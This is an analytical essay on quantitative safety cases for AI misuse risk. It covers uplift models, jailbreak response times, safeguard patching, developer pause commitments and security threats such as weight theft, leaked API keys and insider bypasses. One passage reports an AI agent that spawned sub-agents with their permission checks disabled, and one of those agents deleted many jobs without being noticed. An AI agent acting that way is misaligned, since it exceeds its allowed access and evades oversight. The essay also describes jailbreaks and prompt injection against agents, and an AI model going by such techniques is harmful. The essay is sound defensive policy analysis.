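The developer then compares the estimate with its threshold, which Clymer and colleagues describe in two ways. In the box that introduces their top claim, C0, the assistant must not "pose risk above a certain level", which reads like a limit on total risk. In the claim tree, C0 requires that the assistant not "increase risk" above the threshold, and the uplift model accordingly calculates an increase. C2 again refers to posing risk, and their simulation of a sudden jailbreak also calculates total risk, without subtracting the harm expected if the assistant did not exist.

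With a limit of 40 units, the developer in the example can release the model if the limit applies to added risk, which is 34.7 units, but not if it applies to total risk, which is 44.6. Total risk can never be lower than added risk, so a developer that keeps total risk below the limit meets both versions, while one that shows only a small uplift meets just the version for added risk.

A limit on total risk can be impossible to meet, even for a harmless model. If the limit in the example were 5 units, the 10 units expected without the assistant would already exceed it. Under a limit on added risk, the developer is responsible only for what its own product changes. But suppose two companies release equally capable assistants that each take half a day per request to evade. If either company withdrew its assistant, attackers could use the other, so each company could report an uplift of about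 zero even though the two assistants together add 34.7 units. Companies can avoid this problem by measuring uplift against a world with no capable AI assistants, instead of one in which only their own is missing.

The choice also affects how much credit a developer gets for measures that protect society in other ways. Clymer and colleagues leave these measures out of their safety case, but note that the model can represent them as a lower D or a lower chance of success. Halving D in the example would reduce total risk to 22.3 units and uplift to 17.3, with no change to the safeguards.

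### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. Without such changes, most of the assumptions can make the estimate too low.

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt. If the assistant lets someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, the model leaves that person out and the estimate is too low. This is a greater concern for cyberattacks than for months of laboratory work. The worked example ignores the two-week minimum. If all ten attempts lasted at least that long, every harm figure in the example's first table would be 26% higher.

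2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time. The estimate is too low if an easier attack attracts more people. In a separate model of biological attacks, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumes that AI able to teach the necessary skills would double the share of science and engineering graduates who try. If the safeguarded assistant in the example raised the number of attempts from 10 to 20, the uplift would be 79.3 instead of 34.7. Uneven timing would not change the expected harm if the number of attempts stayed the same, but it would affect how soon harm followed a new jailbreak.

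3. Attempts are independent. For a given chance of success, this assumption has no effect on expected harm, because averages add up whether or not the attempts are linked. It does affect how bad a single year can be. With independent attempts, the example has at least one success in about one year in 23. If all ten always succeeded or failed together, there would be ten successes in one year in 224. The estimate becomes too low if attackers learn from one another, because later attempts then have a better chance of success than the curve suggests.

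4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. This gives too low an estimate if AI also makes successful attacks more damaging, or if visible progress encourages people to continue for longer. It gives too high an estimate if identity checks and the threat of being reported to the police frighten people away, or if jailbreaks make the answers less reliable.

5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. The estimate is too low because attackers can adapt. Suppose ten of the 60 requests take three days each to get answered and the other 50 take no extra time, so that evasion again costs 30 days. Doing those ten tasks without AI would take only 20 extra days, since the assistant saves two days per task. An attacker who does this needs 80 days instead of 90, and the uplift rises from 34.7 to 42.8.

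6. Novices aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more. If extra requests help, an attacker with a working jailbreak can ask them quickly and make up for lost time, so the estimate is too low.

How much these errors matter depends on the type of attack. The model best suits slow projects that require many separate answers. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

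### Making the uplift estimate conservative

Premise C2.2.3 requires conservative assumptions and conservative values for the model's inputs, and it rests on "expert assessment" alone. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants.

The experts can't make an uplift estimate conservative by choosing pessimistic values throughout, because uplift is the harm expected with the assistant minus the harm expected without it. They need to overstate the first and understate the second. If they pessimistically assume that an attack without AI takes 120 days instead of 180, the expected harm without the assistant rises from 10.0 to 27.1 units and the uplift falls from 34.7 to 17.6, which makes the assistant look safer.

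The number of attempts raises a similar problem. If the assistant would increase attempts from 10 to 20, a cautious developer might set the number of attempts, *a*, to 20 throughout the calculation. The uplift would then be 69.3, still below the correct 79.3, because the developer has also added 10 attempts to the world without the assistant.

Clymer and colleagues recommend choosing an upper bound for the request rate, Q, to keep the case conservative. This is cautious when the developer uses the rate to decide how many requests the red team can get answered with a jailbreak before it is patched, because a higher rate gives the team more answers from each jailbreak. In the equation for p_post, however, a higher rate lowers the estimated uplift. If the novice in the example makes two requests per day and p_pre stays the same, 60 days of progress require 120 requests. Evasion then takes 60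 days instead of 30, and the uplift falls from 34.7 to 17.1. A cautious developer would therefore use a high rate in the patching test and a low one in the equation, unless a single jailbreak works for every request, in which case the rate hardly matters.

### Asking forecasters for the risk

A developer can avoid some of these choices by asking people to estimate the overall risk directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first unconditionally and then under various assumptions about AI.

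| Condition | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same capability, with safeguards against jailbreaks, closed model weights and mandatory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

By these medians, the protective measures remove almost 90% of the increase from 0.3% to 1.25%. The survey doesn't show how much of this reduction a developer can credit to its own safeguards, because the last forecast assumes both model safeguards and DNA screening, and a developer can't require every DNA supplier to check its customers.

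Subtracting 0.3% from 0.4% doesn't give the uplift either. The 0.3% is a forecast for 2028 that includes whatever AI the experts already expected, whereas R(none) is the risk without the assistant. Screening would also stop some people who don't use AI. With screening in place, the risk without AI could be lower than 0.3%, so AI's contribution could be larger than the apparent 0.1 percentage points.

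Even 0.1 percentage points would be a substantial risk. It is a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year, which is 10,000 times Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million. The epidemic in the survey is also at least a hundred times deadlier than the event their limit applies to. However, their limit is for a single AI system, while the survey covers all AI systems.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. That result met the condition for the experts' 1.5% forecast. They may still have been right about the consequences of that capability.

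A newer study compared forecasts with a laboratory experiment. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to building a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from summer 2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with AI. The difference was not statistically significant.

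In the uplift model, this trial provides one rough point on p_none and another on p_pre, with no clear gap between them. This does not necessarily contradict the AI Security Institute's finding that AI helps non-experts write feasible protocols, since the trial tested laboratory work. If the groups were about equal in size, only about five people succeeded without AI and four with it, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Later models may also help more than those tested.

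Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* how 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the outcome. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with AI. Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. The groups were small and the differences between them uncertain. Even so, a developer that relies on "expert assessment" has reason to consult good forecasters as well as specialists.

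The forecasters also estimated the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidental releases. After they learned the results, their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They then considered a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Their median forecast rose to 0.7%, about twice the original figure, although AI would make novices five times as likely to succeed in that trial. A developer therefore can't assume that risk rises in proportion to skill. The forecast includes accidents and attacks by trained scientists, and better help for novices would leave much of that risk unchanged.

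### Building an estimate from separate factors

Other researchers divide the route to harm into factors, estimate each one and multiply them. Righetti does this for biological attacks by individuals or very small groups, using six parameters: the number of people of each educational background, the share able to make a virus, the share stopped before they succeed, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

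Righetti estimates that AI able to coach people in laboratory work and attack planning would increase the number of people capable of making a virus from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 per year. The probability would rise sevenfold, less than the elevenfold rise in capable people, mainly because most of the newly capable people belong to groups in which Righetti considers an attempt less likely. The six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave median estimates of 2,000 deaths per year without such AI and 8,000 with it. Both sets of estimates have very wide ranges and assume no new protective measures.

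Righetti's comparison of historical epidemics also shows how hard it is to choose D. In most of the estimates examined, the average is between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. This choice would scale every harm figure in the uplift model, and red-team results could not correct it.

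For cyberattacks, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. They calculate expected annual losses as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

The product of the first two factors is *a* in Clymer and colleagues' model. Murray and colleagues allow AI to change all four factors, while the uplift model holds the number of attempts and the damage fixed. To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues use MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue, to break each attack into steps, such as gaining access or moving through a network. Experts estimate each step's chance of success given that the previous step succeeded, and their model multiplies these estimates.

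Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers without AI. They then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks. For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine human experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the roles of five different experts. They ran simulations to combine the estimates and their uncertainty.

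Estimated losses were higher with the AI available in late 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor was the main cause of the increase across all of them, which is some evidence against holding attempts and damage fixed. But most of the estimates came from the simulated experts. In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average for probabilities, but up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. For the increase in total losses, the gap could exceed a factor of ten.

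The fall in expected losses in the other two scenarios may also be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often replaced a wide, skewed range with a narrower one, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and recommend using the estimates mainly to compare risks.

They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, so their results describe models without safeguards. They suggest that a later version could include safeguards as a multiplier, equal to the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This would be simpler than using the time-cost curves, but the right multiplier depends on the attackers as well as the safeguards. In the worked example, where evasion takes half a day per request, 54% of the uplift remains if people invest 60 days on average, which gives a multiplier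 of 0.54. If they invest 30 days on average, the same safeguards leave 36%.

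## Response time after release

An uplift estimate applies to the safeguards as they were when the red team tested them. Clymer and colleagues point out that after release, far more people look for jailbreaks and share what they find, which can raise the risk sharply. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expected jailbreakers to develop techniques against its classifiers over time, and left open whether defenders would keep up.

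People start looking for jailbreaks as soon as a model is released. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information from it on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the hacker's post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. A developer needs a way to judge such claims and enough time to act on the ones that are true.

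### Three policies and a grace period

The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example follows three policies:

1. Evaluate before release, and deploy the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. Keep evaluating while the model is in use. Red-teamers can spend months on the search.
3. Correct a dangerous deployment within one month. If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the model.

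The one-month grace period is the time a developer allows itself to bring risk back down after seeing it rise. Clymer and colleagues call its length arbitrary. A real developer would replace the month with a cautious estimate of how long it needs to respond, and would ideally run response drills before release.

Premise C2.1 is that the developer will meet this deadline, but the paper gives two versions of it. In the summary, the month begins when the developer sees risk rising towards the threshold. In the full claim tree, it begins when the developer identifies risk above the threshold, so a developer could satisfy C2.1 and still exceed the threshold for a month. The rest of the argument works only with the earlier start, because the one-month forecast in C2.2 and its comparison with the threshold in C2.3 keep risk below the threshold only if the developer acts before risk reaches it.

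A forecast based on past results can miss a sudden jailbreak. C2.2.4 therefore requires an upper bound on the risk that would emerge over the next month or more if the safeguards stopped working overnight. The month excludes the time needed to notice the problem. If a developer needs six weeks to discover a jailbreak and four weeks to fix it, the bound has to cover ten weeks.

### Simulating a sudden failure

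Clymer and colleagues support C2.2.4 with a simulation, which works as follows:

1. The program gives each attempt a random start date.
2. Until a chosen day, each attacker's chance of success follows the curve for the safeguarded assistant.
3. On that day, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. For each attempt under way, the program finds the point on the unprotected curve that gives the same chance of success.
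4. The attacker continues from that point at the unprotected rate.
5. The program counts successes per day, multiplies them by the damage per success and converts the result to an annual rate. Many runs together give a smooth curve.

In the worked example from the uplift calculation, an attacker's work takes 60 days with the unprotected assistant and 90 days with the safeguarded one. If the safeguards fail 45 days into the work, the attacker is halfway through and needs 30 more days instead of 45.

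In Clymer and colleagues' published run, risk rises quickly after the jailbreak, crosses the threshold three months later and then levels off. They conclude that a one-month grace period is short enough. Even if nobody can fix the jailbreak, the developer has about two months to notice the problem and still has time to restrict access. But the three months come from example inputs, so they can't be used to estimate how long a real developer would have.

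The simulation assumes that the assistant behaves like the unprotected model once the safeguards fail, and that an attacker's further progress depends only on their current chance of success and which assistant is available. It also assumes that the jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts. This last assumption is the hardest to defend, for the same reason that the uplift model's assumption of a fixed number of attempts is hard to defend.

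The result also depends on when the program counts a success. The printed pseudo-code counts it at the end of the time the person is willing to spend, even if they finish earlier. Someone willing to spend 200 days who finishes after 80 would therefore count as succeeding on day 200. This does not change the long-run average, but it delays the harm in a simulation meant to measure timing. The table shows the worked example with successes counted at the end of the attempt and when the work is finished, assuming nobody repairs the safeguards.

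| Time since the safeguards failed | Harm per year, counted when the attempt ends | Harm per year, counted when the work is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| Just after | 44.6 | 66.9 |
| 30 days | 57.3 | 86.0 |
| Just before 60 days | 73.6 | 110.4 |
| After 60 days | 73.6 | 73.6 |

If the limit is 60 units of total risk, the developer has about 35 days by the first method and no time by the second. Risk jumps at once in the last column because every attacker starts working one and a half times as fast, including those who had almost finished. It then exceeds its long-run level for a while, because people who began under the safeguards finish early. After a complete failure, this surge would cross even a limit of 80 units in about three weeks, although the unprotected model's long-run risk is only 73.6.

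The pseudo-code also appears to double-count the progress an attacker makes before the jailbreak, which overstates the risk. The two errors do not reliably cancel out, so a developer should correct both before relying on the simulation for C2.2.4.

A short period above the limit may cause little harm. If the developer in the example restores the safeguards after 30 days, the failure adds about 2.8 units of expected harm, compared with 44.6 in an ordinary year. A developer therefore has to decide whether its threshold applies to the rate on any day or to the total over a year.

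### Harms that are too fast for repair

Clymer and colleagues concede that their method fails when an attacker can cause large-scale harm within days, because the developer probably could not update the safeguards in time. They leave such threats as an open question.

A slow attack can cause the same problem if the attacker needs the model only briefly. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might quickly get a detailed plan from a model and then carry it out over weeks or months without further help. A patch cannot remove answers the attacker has already saved. Anthropic provisionally left these cases out of its main analysis, reasoning that a person with months to spend would gain far more from continuing advice.

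The next table gives the extra harm from one complete failure of the safeguards in the worked example, depending on how soon the developer repairs them and how quickly attackers can collect the answers they need. The last column assumes that anyone who has an attempt under way when the safeguards fail, or who starts one before the repair, immediately gets all the answers they still need.

| Developer repairs the safeguards after | Attackers make one request per day | Attackers collect all remaining answers at once |
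|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 30 days | 2.8 | 5.7 |

Repairing the safeguards in two days instead of 30 prevents more than 90% of the extra harm when attackers work through their questions day by day, but only about 40% when they can collect everything at once. Where attackers can do that, a developer has to rely mainly on preventing the jailbreak.

### How quickly developers can repair safeguards

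In a 2025 report, Anthropic tested whether past jailbreaks can help block later ones. It split about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming by date. It then had language models write variations on the attacks in the earlier half and trained a new classifier on those variations. The success rate of the attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

This is good evidence that a patch can block more than the exact wording a red-teamer reported. But both halves came from the same exercise, so many later attacks may have been refinements of earlier ones. A success rate of 0.53% also leaves about 40 working prompts out of 8,000, and an attacker may need only one. Anthropic expects some new attacks to get around such patches entirely.

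Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took one to two hours. Deploying it could take days. Anthropic says it can often make such adjustments within one to ten days, whereas an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness could require new defences that take weeks or months to develop. Developing those defences could use up the whole grace period.

Patching can also make a classifier less useful to ordinary users. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the share of harmless questions that the classifier blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5% after patching. Anthropic believes that training on more harmless biology would reduce this share, but a developer that patches often would have to keep bringing it back down.

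All these times start when the developer learns of the jailbreak. Anthropic runs its bounty programme partly to learn of jailbreaks sooner and partly to check its monitoring. Participants are trying to get past the safeguards, so Anthropic can run its offline classifiers on their traffic and see how many successful attacks the classifiers detect. It also hires firms to watch black markets. If jailbreaks sell there for more than the bounty pays, people who find them have a reason not to report them.

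Anthropic's report gives the official responsible for the company's safety policy 30 days to investigate and take corrective action if the company learns of a change that could seriously weaken its argument. This deadline is about as long as the grace period in Clymer and colleagues' example, but it does not depend on a forecast of when risk would cross a numerical limit.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

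Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. The US government had applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

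According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, says the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The only source used here for the government's reasons is therefore Anthropic, which disagreed with them.

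Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. It objected that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, developers could hardly release new models. Thousands of hours of red-teaming before launch had not found a universal jailbreak.

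Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

The episode shows that a developer can cut off access much faster than a one-month grace period requires. The order did not cover American users, but they lost access too, because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. A developer that plans to respond to a jailbreak by serving only verified users would therefore need identity checks in place beforehand.

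However, the case provides little evidence about whether a developer would follow the third policy voluntarily, because Anthropic acted under a legal order even though it judged that the model should stay available. Clymer and colleagues' method might well have supported that judgment, since a jailbreak that gives attackers no new ability adds nothing to expected harm.

### A scale for jailbreak severity

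The dispute over Fable 5 arose partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. After the redeployment, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It combines four scores:

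| Factor | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available |
| Breadth | How many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique |

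If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Assessors can assign a higher level, for example if no fix is likely soon.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have scored highly, assuming no other tool could find it. The same output today would be CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would also be CJS-0, because other models could do everything it showed.

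The capability score has the same weakness as an uplift estimate that takes competitors' products as given, because each company can point to the other's jailbroken model. The developer also benefits from a low score, so outside assessors would make the scale more credible.

The scale is more useful for setting priorities than for estimating harm. It does not account for how many people are attempting attacks, how much damage a successful attack would cause, or how long the jailbreak will keep working. A developer would need all three to calculate whether a CJS-3 jailbreak pushes risk above the developer's threshold.

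Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. The safety case would require action much earlier, when a forecast first shows risk approaching the limit.

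### Whether a developer will restrict access

Clymer and colleagues support C2.1 only with the policies, which amount to the developer's promise to act as described in C2.1. The promise matters most when a jailbreak can't be fixed, because the developer can then respond only by restricting a product that customers pay for.

Anthropic once made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. It said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive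 gave *TIME* much the same explanation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still commits the company to delaying development or deployment if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. This commitment applies only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as able to replace Anthropic's whole research staff or to accelerate AI progress dramatically. A model could help novices make biological weapons long before it met that definition.

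For models that pose this lesser but still serious danger, Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025. That supports C3, the premise that safeguards stay in place, but gives less support to C2.1, because the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the two commitments don't cover. If Anthropic goes ahead despite high risk, its regular Risk Reports must explain why it believes the benefits justify doing so.

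Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they doubted that Anthropic would have paused anyway, and an earlier version of the policy had let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. They also mention Anthropic's argument that the old rule discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger costly measures or a pause. A safety case with a numerical threshold has the same problem. If crossing the threshold means withdrawing the product, the people who choose the inputs have a reason to keep the risk estimate low.

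In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that nothing in the new policy requires Anthropic to stop a release, and that the company no longer commits to keeping the practical ability to pause or restrict a model. He fears that without this preparation, Anthropic may not even consider pausing or restricting one. The suspension of Fable 5 four months later showed that the company could still switch a model off, but only for everyone at once.

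OpenAI has been willing to delay releases. In August 2026 it paused some of its work on its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the model is the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability and that OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that only a small group of trusted testers was to get the most powerful cyber capabilities.

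OpenAI then pulled the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Thezvi's post on that decision calls the model insufficiently aligned, a concern about the model's own behavior rather than about users getting past its safeguards.

These decisions are evidence for the first policy, under which a developer does not release a model until the risk is low enough. They are weaker evidence for the third because, although delaying a release is expensive, no customer depends on the product yet. No developer in these cases withdrew a model already in public use because its own estimate of misuse risk had crossed a limit.

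A safety case can account for this doubt by assigning a probability to the developer keeping its promise. In the worked example, a failure that the developer repairs within 30 days adds 2.8 units of harm. If the developer does nothing, the failure adds about 31 units in the first year, counting each success when the work is finished. A one-in-ten chance that the developer does nothing doubles the expected extra harm, from 2.8 to about 5.6 units.

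## Infrastructure security as a premise

The estimates so far assume that every attacker has to deal with the safeguards. In the claim tree this is premise C3, that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available. Clymer and colleagues support it with the developer's policies on testing and responding to risk, and with a judgement that no actor outside the company seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards.

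This is weak support for a premise the whole estimate depends on. The policies cover when to test the safeguards and when to restrict access, but not who may change a classifier's settings or copy the model. The judgement about outsiders leaves out employees and contractors. It also leaves out mistakes, which need no motive, and people who bypass the safeguards without removing them.

### The assumptions inside C3

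C3 is easier to check if the developer splits it into five assumptions. For each one, the last column of the table gives an invented chance that a given attacker gets unprotected access because the assumption is false.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has stolen the model weights | A thief publishes a copy | 1% |
| Insiders cannot switch the safeguards off | An employee exempts an accomplice's account | 1% |
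| Every route to the model passes through the safeguards | A platform for contractors skips the classifiers | 5% |
| Credentials have not leaked | A stolen key opens an exempt account | 3% |
| Logs are complete | Nobody notices the other failures | None directly |

The chances add up to 10%. This is a conservative estimate of the share of attackers who get unprotected access, because some might benefit from two failures and be counted twice.

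Stolen credentials bypass some safeguards, but not always the classifiers. An API key lets a program use the model through a particular account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys from companies they had broken into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests sent with an ordinary customer's key still go through the classifiers, but the thief avoids the identity check, which the customer has already passed, and any ban falls on the customer. A key from an internal system or an exempt account can also bypass the classifiers.

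Incomplete logs matter even though they give no one access, because bans, offline monitoring and many patches start from logs, as does any investigation into whether another assumption has failed. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an example from inside Anthropic. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, that agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Nobody was trying to misuse the model in this case, but the same gap in logging could have hidden an insider who was.

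Developers keep no record of some conversations because they let certain customers use their models under "zero data retention". Anthropic is now moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, arguing that a weapons project or hacking campaign may consist of requests that look harmless individually. Customers who chose zero retention to protect their own secrets would have to give it up.

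### The security term

Let q be the chance that the safeguards do not apply to an attacker. The estimate then becomes

uplift = (1 − q) × protected + q × unprotected.

In the worked example, the uplift is 34.7 units of harm a year with safeguards and 63.6 without them. If q is 10%, the result is 0.9 × 34.7 + 0.1 × 63.6 = 37.6 units. The next table also includes the case where safeguards reduce the protected term to zero.

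| q | Uplift, safeguards from the worked example | Uplift, perfect safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.7 | 0 |
| 1% | 35.0 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 6.4 |
| 25% | 41.9 | 15.9 |

A q of 10% raises the estimate by only 8% when safeguards are mediocre, but when they are perfect, security failures account for all 6.4 units. A developer with a limit of 5 units would have to keep q below about 8%, however well its classifiers worked. Red-teaming the finished product cannot show whether q is that low, because red-teamers attack a copy of the model with its safeguards on.

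The formula simplifies by sorting attackers into two groups. Attackers who use a setting that disables the classifiers still face the model's refusal training, so counting them as facing no safeguards is cautious. Treating weight theft like any other failure is not cautious, because theft is permanent. The developer can patch a jailbreak, ban an account or withdraw the product, but none of this affects a copy on someone else's computers, so the one-month grace period in C2.1 is worthless after a theft. The chance of theft also accumulates. If thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing and publishing the weights, the chance over five years is nearly 10%.

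### Why attackers find the unguarded route

The share of a developer's traffic that skips the safeguards is a poor estimate of q, because attackers look for the weakest route and so aren't spread across the routes in the same way as other users. Suppose a platform for contractors carries 0.1% of all traffic and has no classifiers. If one attacker in five tries to get work as a contractor and half of those succeed, q is 10%, a hundred times the platform's share of traffic.

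There is some evidence that people do behave this way. Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project, linked to a military institute, to make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that the user then used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to try less restricted models. *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds that after Anthropic banned the accounts, the same people repeatedly tried to reach Claude through zero-data-retention services. Neither account describes a successful attempt, but an estimate based on traffic shares would miss these searches for models with weaker safeguards and services that kept no records.

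*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* examines the risk that someone could hijack an agent that has broad internet access and is exempt from the classifiers. The attacker would use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that this would give meaningful help with a biological weapon, partly because a working method would also provide free computing for ordinary tasks. Many people would want that, yet no significant operation of this kind has come to light. This is better evidence against large operations than against small ones, because someone building a weapon may need only dozens of answers and has every reason to stay unnoticed, while someone who wants free computing needs a steady supply from many agents.

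Better safeguards can also raise q. Anthropic expects that stricter identity checks, limits on zero data retention and defences against copying will make weight theft comparatively more attractive. Suppose a developer increases the time needed to get each request past the safeguards from half a day to two days, which reduces the protected term to zero, and q rises from 5% to 15% as attackers turn to weight theft. The uplift falls from 36.1 to 9.5 units, but a developer who assumed that q would stay at 5% would have reported 3.2 units, a third of the true figure.

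### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale for protecting model weights comes from the American research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways of stealing weights and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Each security level on the scale is the protection needed to hold off one of these classes.

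| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL5 is meant to be very hard to reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the attackers SL5 is designed to stop as having expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, and says only that SL5 protection could "plausibly" thwart them.

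The attackers Clymer and colleagues consider are novices with less than $30,000. They could not carry out an operation of this kind, but they could download a copy of the model that someone else had stolen and published, just as they can use an expert's jailbreak. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It put the cost of running a leading model, once someone has the weights, at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. At that price, 60 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about 60 cents, although the user would have to rent hardware large enough for the model.

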